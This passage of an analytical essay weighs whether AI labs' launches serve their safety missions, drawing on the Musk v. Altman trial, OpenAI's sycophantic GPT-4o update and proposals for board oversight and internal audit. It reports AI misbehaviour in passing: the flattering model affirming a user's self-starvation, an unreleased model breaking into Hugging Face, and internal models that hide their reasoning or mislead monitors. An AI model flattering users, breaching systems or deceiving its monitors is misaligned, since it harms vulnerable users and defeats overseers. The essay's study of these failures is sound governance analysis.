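- *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can earn them back. A lab that invests in models whose workings people can understand may later find that customers prefer them.

The paper then compares two releases. OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought this was a weaker signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety than it might have been, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's success had pushed other companies to hurry out their own products. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. The paper counts this as the more convincing signal, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue and avoided adding to the rush.

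Whether a delay really separates a careful lab from a commercial one depends on its price. Suppose that waiting costs any lab revenue *R*, and that a reputation for caution is worth *B*. A lab that cares about safety also values the extra safety itself, at *S*. The careful lab will wait if *B* + *S* is greater than *R*, while a purely commercial lab will wait only if *B* is greater than *R*. So the delay tells observers which kind of lab they are looking at only when

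*B* < *R* < *B* + *S*

If waiting is cheap, both labs will do it. If it is ruinous, neither will.

Anthropic's delay is hard to place on this scale. Being first with a popular chatbot turned out to be worth a fortune, but hardly anyone knew that in 2022. Anthropic was a small company that would have struggled to serve millions of users, and a reputation for caution helped it recruit researchers and attract investors. The delay was probably a real sacrifice, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks now. Anthropic also made this choice before it had much revenue, so the choice is weak evidence of how the company would treat a finished model today, when waiting could cost it far more.

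The comparison with OpenAI is also complicated because OpenAI didn't intend ChatGPT's launch as a message about safety and expected it to attract much less attention than it did. CSET notes that not all signals are intentional. Observers can still learn from an unintentional signal, but it shows what a company does by habit or under pressure, which may differ from what its leaders want.

Most launches are poor signals of a lab's priorities. A new product usually makes money, so a lab will launch it whether it wants the money for its own sake or to pay for safety research.

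### How much a launch should change someone's mind

The difference between weak and strong evidence is easier to see with numbers. The ones in this example are illustrative and don't estimate anything about OpenAI. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a lab's priorities have shifted towards commerce and that they haven't. The lab then opens a store. The observer thinks that a lab whose priorities had shifted would do this with a probability of 90%, and that a lab with unchanged priorities would do it with a probability of 60%, because it also needs revenue. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, gives

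(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

Next, the observer learns that the lab skipped a safety review in order to open the store. A lab whose priorities had shifted might do this 30% of the time, and one with unchanged priorities only 5% of the time. Starting from 60%, the new figure is

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.20 = 90%

| What the observer learns | Chance of this if priorities have shifted | Chance if they haven't | Probability of a shift afterwards |
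|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| The lab opens a store | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| It skipped a safety review to do so | 30% | 5% | 90% |

Even in a lab that has drifted, the skipped review is far less common than the launch, but it raises the observer's estimate that the lab has drifted by three times as many percentage points. This is because the skipped review is 6 times as likely in a lab that has drifted as in one that hasn't, while the launch is only 1.5 times as likely. A launch alone is weak evidence of drift, and the way a lab goes about it is much stronger evidence.

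A lab whose priorities have shifted has a 70% chance of doing the review, compared with 95% for a lab whose priorities haven't. An observer who learns that the lab did the review should therefore lower the probability of a shift from 60% to about 53%, which is close to the estimate before the launch. People outside the company often can't be sure whether the lab did the review. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that it did should put the probability of a shift at about 71%, midway between the 53% for a lab that did the review and the 90% for a lab that skipped it.

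Critics usually point to a series of launches, and weak evidence can add up. Five launches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability of a shift from 50% to 88% if each were independent evidence. But a lab that has opened one store and hired people to run it will probably launch related products whatever its priorities are, so the fifth launch adds much less than the first. Defenders of the labs would also dispute the 60% chance that a faithful lab would open a store. If a lab can't pursue its mission without revenue, that chance might be 85%, and the launch would then raise the probability of a shift only from 50% to 51%.

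Resignations are only modest evidence of a shift in priorities. In a company with thousands of employees, some safety researchers will leave unhappy under almost any set of priorities, and the unhappy ones are more likely to write for a newspaper. Departing researchers' accounts can be much better evidence, especially when they are specific enough for someone else to check, like Leike's complaint about computing power.

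### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, took a version of the mission-drift argument to court. He first sued in February 2024, and the case went to trial before a federal jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. His lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman, with the help of Microsoft's money, had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission and enriched themselves, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). California Insider reports that Musk said they had tricked him out of $38 million in donations. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, a reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and the removal of both men from their posts.

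Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. OpenAI answered that Musk had been content with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it. That is a fair reason to doubt his motives, particularly as he runs an AI business, but OpenAI's priorities could have shifted regardless of why he sued.

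The legal claim was also narrower than the critics' argument. A charity may own a business and sell products, and its priorities can change a great deal without anyone breaking the law. Musk had to show that OpenAI's leaders had wronged the charity or its donors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that the risk of AI causing human extinction was outside the scope of the trial, so the jury would not decide whether OpenAI's products were safe.

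David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, came closest to addressing launches. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe, according to the Mendocino Voice. He was judging how a launch took place, which usually provides stronger evidence, but he relied on a version of events that Musk's lawyers had supplied. He also thought that the nonprofit had given up a great deal of value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return.

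OpenAI argued in its defence that commercial success had made the charity rich. Its lawyer put the nonprofit's stake in the business at about $200 billion, and asked Schizer whether lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more. Altman told the court that OpenAI had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world. The company also played recorded testimony from McCauley and its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, to show that its leaders had believed huge outside investment was necessary, according to The American Bazaar (2026). This defence works well against the charge that somebody stole the charity's money, but less well against the charge of drift, because a nonprofit can become much wealthier while it loses influence over what the business does each week.

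On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, finding that Musk had sued after the legal deadline. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports the defence's argument that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit company, and supported them, long before he sued.

The verdict rested on a finding that Musk had waited too long to sue. It did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, whether Altman had misled anyone about a safety review, or whether selling products had made the company less careful. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's priorities stayed the same, or that the jury accepted the testimony critics favor. Musk said he would appeal, but he would have to overturn the finding on timing before he could get a ruling on the mission itself.

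## The case that launches serve the mission

Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's leaders explain under oath why they think its products serve its mission. Their testimony and what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about themselves contain four claims, any of which could be right even if the others are wrong. The labs claim that product revenue pays for research that donations can't, that wide access to AI spreads its benefits, that a lab without leading products has no say in how the industry behaves, and that releasing systems in steps reveals faults that laboratory tests miss.

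### Paying for the research

Altman traces OpenAI's need for money to 2017, when its software beat the top human players of the video game Dota 2. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that the win made the founders realise how much more computing power they needed, because he saw no other way to make AI more capable quickly.

Donations were not going to fund OpenAI's mission. Musk gave about $38 million after pledging $1 billion, Bloomberg Government reports, and he stopped his quarterly payments when the other founders refused him control of a planned for-profit arm. Altman and Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion and gave OpenAI the computing capacity to build leading models and sell products based on them. Altman told the court that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to build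 safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, answered that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman replied, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit." Altman has the stronger argument, though neither number is quite the right one. The $200 billion is the estimated value of the nonprofit's shares, not money that people donated or that OpenAI has spent on research. But Stanford's $3 billion is less than a quarter of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and a new AI lab has no rich graduates to ask for donations. Musk had been among the founders who decided OpenAI needed a for-profit entity to attract talent and money, according to OPB.

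So donations probably couldn't have paid for the OpenAI that exists today. The funding claim also requires that the mission needs a lab of that size, and the evidence for that is thinner. Campbell conceded under cross-examination that building advanced AI probably takes a lot of money, but she did not accept that the mission required so much computing power. A smaller lab that only studied how to control AI would need far less. But it would depend on others for access to the strongest models, and its findings would be of little use if the companies building those models ignored them.

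A lab can need investors without needing any particular product. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. But investors do expect sales eventually, and customers now pay for much of the labs' work directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, which suggests that sales have covered most of its spending so far.

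Some products don't help fund a lab's mission, though. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) summarises an August 2026 interview with TIME in which Altman admitted to "missteps" in product direction and said OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He didn't say the missteps had caused the lag. But that year OpenAI wound down its video app, Sora, shelved its web browser, and moved computing power from Sora to its coding agent. OpenAI couldn't use staff and chips for research while they were committed to Sora.

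The most important objection is about where the money goes. Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, said that from 2018 to 2024 the nonprofit had no employees and did "absolutely nothing to further the mission" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). That is an exaggeration, since the nonprofit controlled a subsidiary that was doing the research. Altman pointed to the Foundation's new programmes on Alzheimer's disease and on "resilience", or protecting people as AI advances. These programmes are worthwhile, but they are charity paid for by the business and don't address Leike's complaint, which was about safety research inside the business.

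### Putting AI in people's hands

When asked about the events of 2023, Altman said he had not been trying to do anything "other than make safe AI and distribute it to humanity". On this view, distribution is part of the mission, because a system kept in a laboratory helps very few people directly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025.

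A launch serves the mission on these grounds only if people gain more from the product than they lose and would otherwise have gone without anything similar. The second condition was easier to meet in 2022 than it is now, because several companies now offer free chatbots. If OpenAI closed ChatGPT, most of its users would quickly switch to another one.

A better version of the access argument comes partly from OpenAI's critics. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell's AGI Readiness team worried about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies hold a disproportionate share of the world's AI capability. A lab that built very powerful models and kept them to itself would make this problem worse. Selling access at least lets other people use them.

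But people who use a model don't control it. The company sets the price, decides which requests the model refuses, and can withdraw the model when it likes, as the builders of custom GPTs have found out. Wide access to a chatbot does less to reduce concentrated power than it might seem to. Wide access also means that a mistake reaches every user at once. OpenAI acknowledged that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference", and it had been surprised by how many people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

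### A say in how the industry behaves

Anthropic relies on this claim more than OpenAI does. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants its models to have, Anthropic acknowledges that it considers the technology it is building potentially very dangerous, and calls building it "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the passage and notes that versions of it appear throughout the company's website.

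The argument for launching products is that a lab can't afford to stay at the frontier without selling something, and that legislators and rivals have less reason to listen to a lab that has fallen behind. Anthropic's bet on competing at the frontier succeeds only if three things are true: powerful AI is coming at roughly the same speed whether or not Anthropic takes part, Anthropic's presence makes other companies more careful, and competing with them doesn't make Anthropic less careful.

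Anthropic clearly has a voice on legislation. Lansing reports that it opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed SB 53, which took effect in 2026 and which Lansing considers far weaker. A defender would say that a modest law in force does more good than a strict one that is vetoed, while a critic would say that opposition from a company with Anthropic's reputation made the strict bill easier to reject. Influence over the rules is good for safety only if the lab uses it to get better rules than would have passed otherwise.

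The evidence about rivals is mixed too. When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT and other companies rushed to follow. This supports the labs' claim, since a small company with nothing on the market couldn't slow anybody down. Anthropic now has leading products, but it still doesn't intend to slow down unless the whole industry does. Mowshowitz, a commentator who read its prospectus closely, draws that conclusion but expects it to accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't. OpenAI has begun to use outside assessors too. If the labs are right about influence, we would expect rivals to accept the same kind of check, but political pressure or the Hugging Face breach could explain it just as well.

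Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI speed up Anthropic's own research, with a warning that the business will otherwise lose to its rivals. AI that speeds up AI research is one of the three dangers that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tests for. If Mowshowitz is right, competition is pushing Anthropic, which wanted to set an example, towards something it was supposed to be careful about. This is a serious problem for the bet, because a lab that does whatever its rivals do has little influence, however successful its products are.

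Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that the company's legal purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must weigh this purpose against shareholders' interests. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says the filing gives the company "wiggle room".

In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Few companies write such things about themselves, but listing a risk in a prospectus also protects a company against later shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are weaker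 signals than they seem. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates the danger.

Anthropic has also lost allies in the safety movement because of its position. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" with the movement, which helped create the company. Anthropic's influence depends partly on people believing that it is the careful lab, and those former allies were best placed to vouch for it. It is hard to say how much their loss matters. The claim that launches serve the mission rests on what other labs and governments would have done if Anthropic had stayed small, which nobody can observe.

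### Learning from use

The argument for iterative deployment is easier to test, because labs sometimes publish what went wrong. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it tests for severe risks before a launch, and that for "more subtle or emerging issues", such as changes in tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems".

Some simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a fault turns up in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance of meeting it at least once in *n* conversations is

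1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. In a million conversations, it is almost certain to appear. ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users hold that many in less than an hour. Testers in a lab can't match that volume, and real users also ask for things that testers wouldn't think of.

The formula leaves out two things. Somebody has to recognise and report the fault, or the lab will learn nothing from a million conversations. And each of the roughly ten instances of the fault in those conversations happens to a real person. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (Barnes, 2026) makes the second objection in its headline. People in a drug trial know they are in one and have agreed to it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has usually agreed only to terms of service.

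### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of OpenAI learning from the use of its products is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had been revising the model's personality and helpfulness every few months since launching it in May 2024. This revision made it sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing users at the expense of honesty or usefulness.

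The sycophancy came from the training OpenAI does after a model's initial training. In this stage, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used feedback, newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

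A made-up example shows how this can happen without anybody wanting a flattering model. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

*R* = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *u*

where *m* is the score from the main signal, *u* is the score from users' thumbs, and *w* is the weight on the main signal. An honest answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users. A flattering one gets 5 and 9.

| Weight on the main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
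|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 5.8 | Honesty |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | Flattery |

The honest answer scores higher on the main signal in both rows, but that signal no longer has enough weight to decide the result. OpenAI's real system has many more signals, which makes such a shift harder to notice in advance.

The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat generally looked good, and the small number of users who trialled it seemed to like it. The safety tests were mostly designed to catch harm by malicious users, but here the user was the one at risk. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

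Experienced OpenAI staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to its numbers than to these impressions, mainly because the users in the trial had liked the model. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

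The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' reactions that something was wrong. To reduce the damage, that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty model for about five days.

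OpenAI says the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. One tester posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

In its first statement, which a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a software developer, found that statement "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account a few days later, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. The longer account also announced new rules:

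- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability, made-up facts or a bad personality, can now block a launch. This applies even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the user trials look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision, and volunteers may try some models before everyone else does.
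- OpenAI will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

The first rule matters most because, under it, the testers' doubts might have stopped the April update. But the rule is self-imposed, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't cover flattery, so it depends on managers being willing to hold back a model that users like.

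### What the update shows about iterative deployment

Labs can fairly cite OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o problem as evidence that launches serve the mission. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release and restored the old model within five. It then explained its mistake in unusual detail and changed its launch process in ways that should catch similar faults. Another year of private testing with the same tests might not have revealed the problem at all.

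The first half of the sycophancy episode supports the critics. The fault was common enough for staff to sense it in ordinary conversations before launch, unlike a one-in-100,000 fault that only a huge number of users could reveal. OpenAI could probably have measured it with a few hundred test questions, but had not written them. The small user trial was already a form of step-by-step release, and its result was misleading because it measured whether people liked the model. A larger trial with the same measure would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong result.

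Users' approval helped train flattery into the model, and it also helped lead OpenAI to release the model. This can happen without any advertiser or investor intervening. A company that sells a chatbot naturally watches whether people enjoy using it, and people often enjoy flattery. The commercial pressure that critics describe can therefore work through a metric that everyone involved regards as a measure of quality.

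The new rules didn't end complaints of this kind either. ThePrint reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was defending product-liability lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts. The allegations concern ChatGPT generally rather than those five days in April. If they are right, though, a quick look at user feedback doesn't catch the worst effects of an agreeable chatbot, because a person whose delusion the model is encouraging may well press thumbs-up. And the paying users who wanted GPT-4o returned in August 2025 may have found it good, become attached to it, or both.

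### Faults that users can see and a lab can undo

OpenAI could correct the April update quickly because the fault was visible to users, who complained about it. The company also still had the old version and could switch everybody back to it, although it couldn't take back advice that people had already followed.

Other faults lack one or both of these features. Someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack won't report that it helped. A growing dependence on a chatbot may take months to show, and by then it is hard to say which version caused it. OpenAI accepts part of this and says it tests for biological and cyber risks before release. The disagreement is about the cases in between, such as slow harm to people's mental health, or agents that can send emails and spend money. Robinson wants proof of safety before release for a much wider range of risks than OpenAI does.

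Step-by-step release also can't help with models the company hasn't released, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. ThePrint reports that OpenAI has since frozen some experiments, paused a major training run and tightened its safeguards, and that Altman told TIME that safety matters more than "any company's momentum". Pausing a training run while preparing to sell shares is a real sacrifice, and better evidence for the labs' case than most of what they said in court. But OpenAI did this after a breach that it had not learned to expect from earlier product launches.

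Rare faults also matter more when the harm is severe. A company can reasonably accept ten bad answers in a million conversations to find a fault in a model's tone, provided it fixes the fault within days. If each of the ten gave someone workable help with a biological weapon, OpenAI could restore the old model just as fast, but the recipients would still have that help.

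## The case that weak oversight, not commerce, is the problem

Labs can't undo some kinds of harm after a release, so somebody has to be able to stop the release. People who blame weak oversight for the labs' failures give this job to directors and trustees. They think a lab can sell products and still keep to its mission if its overseers learn of important launches in time, understand them and can block them.

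The argument has four premises:

1. Selling products doesn't by itself pull a lab away from its mission.
2. The overseers hear about important launches before they happen.
3. They understand what a launch could lead to.
4. They can refuse it.

Decent evidence suggests that a charity can own a business without abandoning its mission. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reports that Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI in the case, found that 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. One of his examples was a trust that runs a school for underprivileged children and owns the much larger Hershey chocolate company. But the comparison with OpenAI is limited, because poor chocolate sales would cost the school money, while a bad AI product could cause the kind of harm that OpenAI's charity exists to prevent.

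OpenAI's history counts against the premise that overseers hear about launches in time. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports Helen Toner's testimony to that effect. It is harder to check whether directors understand what managers tell them. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little about it. OpenAI's safety committee has the formal power to refuse a launch, but Stokel-Walker distinguishes between having a legal right to intervene and using it.

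A board has to do all three things to stop a dangerous launch, so the chances multiply:

P(stops it) = P(hears of it) × P(understands it, having heard) × P(refuses it, having understood)

If the chances were 90%, 70% and 50%, which are made-up figures, the board would stop only about 32% of the launches it should stop. Telling it about every launch (raising the 90% to 100%) would increase that to 35%, but ensuring it could always refuse (raising the 50% to 100%) would increase it to 63%. A reform that only gives directors more information therefore helps little if they can't act on it.

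### Why directors depend on the chief executive

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) describes a principal-agent problem between directors and executives. The directors (the principal) are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives (the agents) do the work and know far more about it. The directors are part-time and rely for information on the executives, who may tell them only what they want to hear.

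Oversight can fail without anyone lying. The team building a travel assistant may have known for months that it will be able to spend customers' money, while the chief executive hears a short summary and the board may get a line about "new travel features", or nothing. Directors can't ask about a launch they have never heard of, and if a meeting raises no concerns, they can't tell whether nothing important happened or nobody mentioned it.

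Tasha McCauley, who was on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, had been cautiously optimistic about its nonprofit structure. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony.

### What Schizer told the jury

David Schizer, the former law school dean who testified for Musk's side, said that one of a nonprofit board's most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. If the directors decide that the chief executive isn't advancing the mission, he said, it is appropriate to dismiss that person. He also considered it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information.

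Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Schizer about complaints that OpenAI had launched products without the board's knowledge. Schizer replied, "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem" (*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Business Insider). On skipped safety reviews he said, "What matters is the process issue" (*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). Treating a skipped review as a problem even when no harm results is a sensible rule for boards in general, because a board that excuses harmless lapses will learn why reviews matter only after something goes wrong.

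Schizer based all of these answers on facts that Molo asked him to assume. Wang reports that Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board". The jury decided the case without settling the matter.

Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. OpenAI's expert on nonprofit governance, John Coates of Harvard Law School, said Schizer's testimony was repeatedly wrong. But the specific criticisms that Wang reports concern OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and with its own subsidiary, and don't address Schizer's account of what a chief executive owes a board. A lawyer for Microsoft also objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to judge what a nonprofit board is responsible for. That is a fair answer for a witness, but directors do need to know about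 AI to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Auditors who report to the board

Dismissing a chief executive for failing to inform the board is drastic, and directors can't respond to a launch they don't know about. Schuett proposes that AI labs take the more routine step of setting up an internal audit function, a team that checks how well the company manages risk and reports directly to the board.

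Auditors could attend meetings about test results, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a product team had followed the safety rules. Their main job would be to tell directors how far to trust what executives say about a launch, for instance by warning that the method behind a reassuring safety report is flawed. They wouldn't necessarily announce each launch. Staff could also go to them in confidence. In Schuett's example, an engineer sees signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditors could take the case to the board.

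In an earlier article, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett fits internal audit into a model that banks and many other companies use. Applied to the travel assistant, it would work like this:

- *First line:* The managers and researchers who build the assistant are responsible for its risks. They report on them through the executives in charge of products or research.
- *Second line:* Risk, legal and compliance staff help the builders and challenge their decisions. A chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee.
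- *Third line:* Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board's audit committee.

Directors could therefore hear about the assistant from its builders, the risk staff or the auditors, and the chief executive would have much less control over the auditors' reports than over the builders'. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does some of the work of risk staff, but it answers to the leaders who appoint its members.

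Auditors may still be too slow to stop a particular launch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so a lab could release three between yearly audits. The paper suggests unscheduled reviews for emergencies, such as a release that lacks a required safety sign-off, but even these take six to eight weeks. Schuett thinks auditors might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months if they had found serious flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company.

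Nobody has shown that the three lines of defence model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality studies of the whole model, although 75% of the internal auditors in a 2015 survey said their organisations used it. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. A survey of 37 chief auditors at multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but perceived risk may differ from actual risk. Senior managers can win auditors over informally, and few people know both auditing and AI.

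Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to some of this in September 2026, when they signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord provides for four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and board scrutiny. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Schuett sees outside auditors as a supplement to internal ones, because outsiders may lack context, visit only occasionally and have no access to the most sensitive research.

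### Which launches should go to a board

Directors who had to approve every update would soon stop reading the papers. A board could instead agree on four questions in advance:

- *Does the launch bring a new capability?* This includes connecting an old model to tools that let it act in new ways.
- *Does it reach a new class of user?* Children and outside developers, for example, bring risks that earlier tests may not have covered.
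- *Does it create a new source of income?* New income changes what managers have reason to pursue.
- *Would it be hard to reverse?* A lab may be unable to withdraw the product within days, or to undo the harm once it has.

One simple rule would be to notify directors before launch if any answer is yes, and to require their vote if the launch is hard to reverse and any other answer is yes. Someone outside the product team should check the answers, since a team in a hurry has an incentive to answer no.

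| Case | New capability | New class of user | New income | Hard to reverse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store for custom chatbots | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Vote |
| Faster version of an approved model | Usually no | No | No | No | Managers decide |
| Advertising | No | Advertisers | Yes | Increasingly | Vote |
| Powerful model used only inside the company | Yes | No | Not directly | Possibly | Vote, if the rule applies |

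A store like OpenAI's should be put to a vote mainly because it lets outsiders publish to the public and connect the model to their own servers, and the lab can't retrieve data users have already sent to them.

A faster version of an approved model can normally launch without board approval, provided someone has checked that only the speed changed. A lower price or room for longer documents can make a model useful for tasks its predecessor did badly. The bigger danger is that managers will skip the safety review because a model is "only a faster version." Directors should hear about any skipped or overruled review, however minor the product.

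Advertising may leave the model unchanged and give safety testers little to examine, but it brings the company a new set of paying customers. Advertisements get harder to switch off as the company comes to depend on the revenue, so directors have the most freedom to refuse them before the company first tests them.

These questions would have missed the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering, because it involved no new users or income. OpenAI reversed the update within days. Missing it is probably acceptable, since better testing by OpenAI's staff would have been a more practical way to catch the problem than a board vote.

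### The model that never launches

Omitting the powerful internal model is a much more serious gap. It may be the most dangerous of the four cases, but a rule that applies only to launches would never bring it to the board.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Unreleased models were also behind the breach of Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

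Gomez and colleagues found in 2025 that outside checks largely left out the risks of using frontier models internally before release. Researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading scientists at the labs, warn that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed," as Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

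A board that reviewed models only at launch could even make matters worse. If it blocked a release, managers might keep using the model internally without board review. The remedy is to notify directors of internal events too, such as a test result that crosses a danger threshold or the first time staff let a model work unsupervised on the company's own systems.

### Too little time and expertise

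Even a board that is given good information may not understand it. Part-time directors can't repeat a laboratory's tests, and they may still depend on the chief executive as much after reading a technical report as they did before.

Labs can appoint directors who know the subject. In September 2026 OpenAI's foundation gave a board seat to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also attends meetings of the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Directors can also do a lot without technical knowledge by asking whether the tests took place, who disagreed with the conclusions, and what the company will do if it is wrong.

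These replies work less well for the most advanced models. Researchers told Mills that some internal models hide their reasoning or mislead their monitors about it. If the people who built a model can't tell what it is doing, a better-qualified board won't be able to either, though it can still treat that uncertainty as a reason to say no.

### Knowledge without power

Directors who fully understand a launch may still be unable to stop it, because they lack the legal right or fear that staff and investors would rebel. In that case, an audit report would help them understand someone else's decision but would not enable them to change it.

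Defenders of better oversight can reply that power is also of little use without knowledge. A board that wants to overrule a popular chief executive needs evidence that will convince other people, and auditors can supply documents where directors might otherwise have only their impressions. It is unclear whether this would have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, and Schuett himself says it is difficult to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

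However, commerce can also weaken the overseers themselves. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that commercial logic took over at OpenAI once its governance commitments had proved fragile. On that account, weak oversight and commercial pressure are parts of the same failure, so it makes little sense to blame only one. Aprill raises a similar worry about directors who sit on the boards of both OpenAI's foundation and its business. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker.

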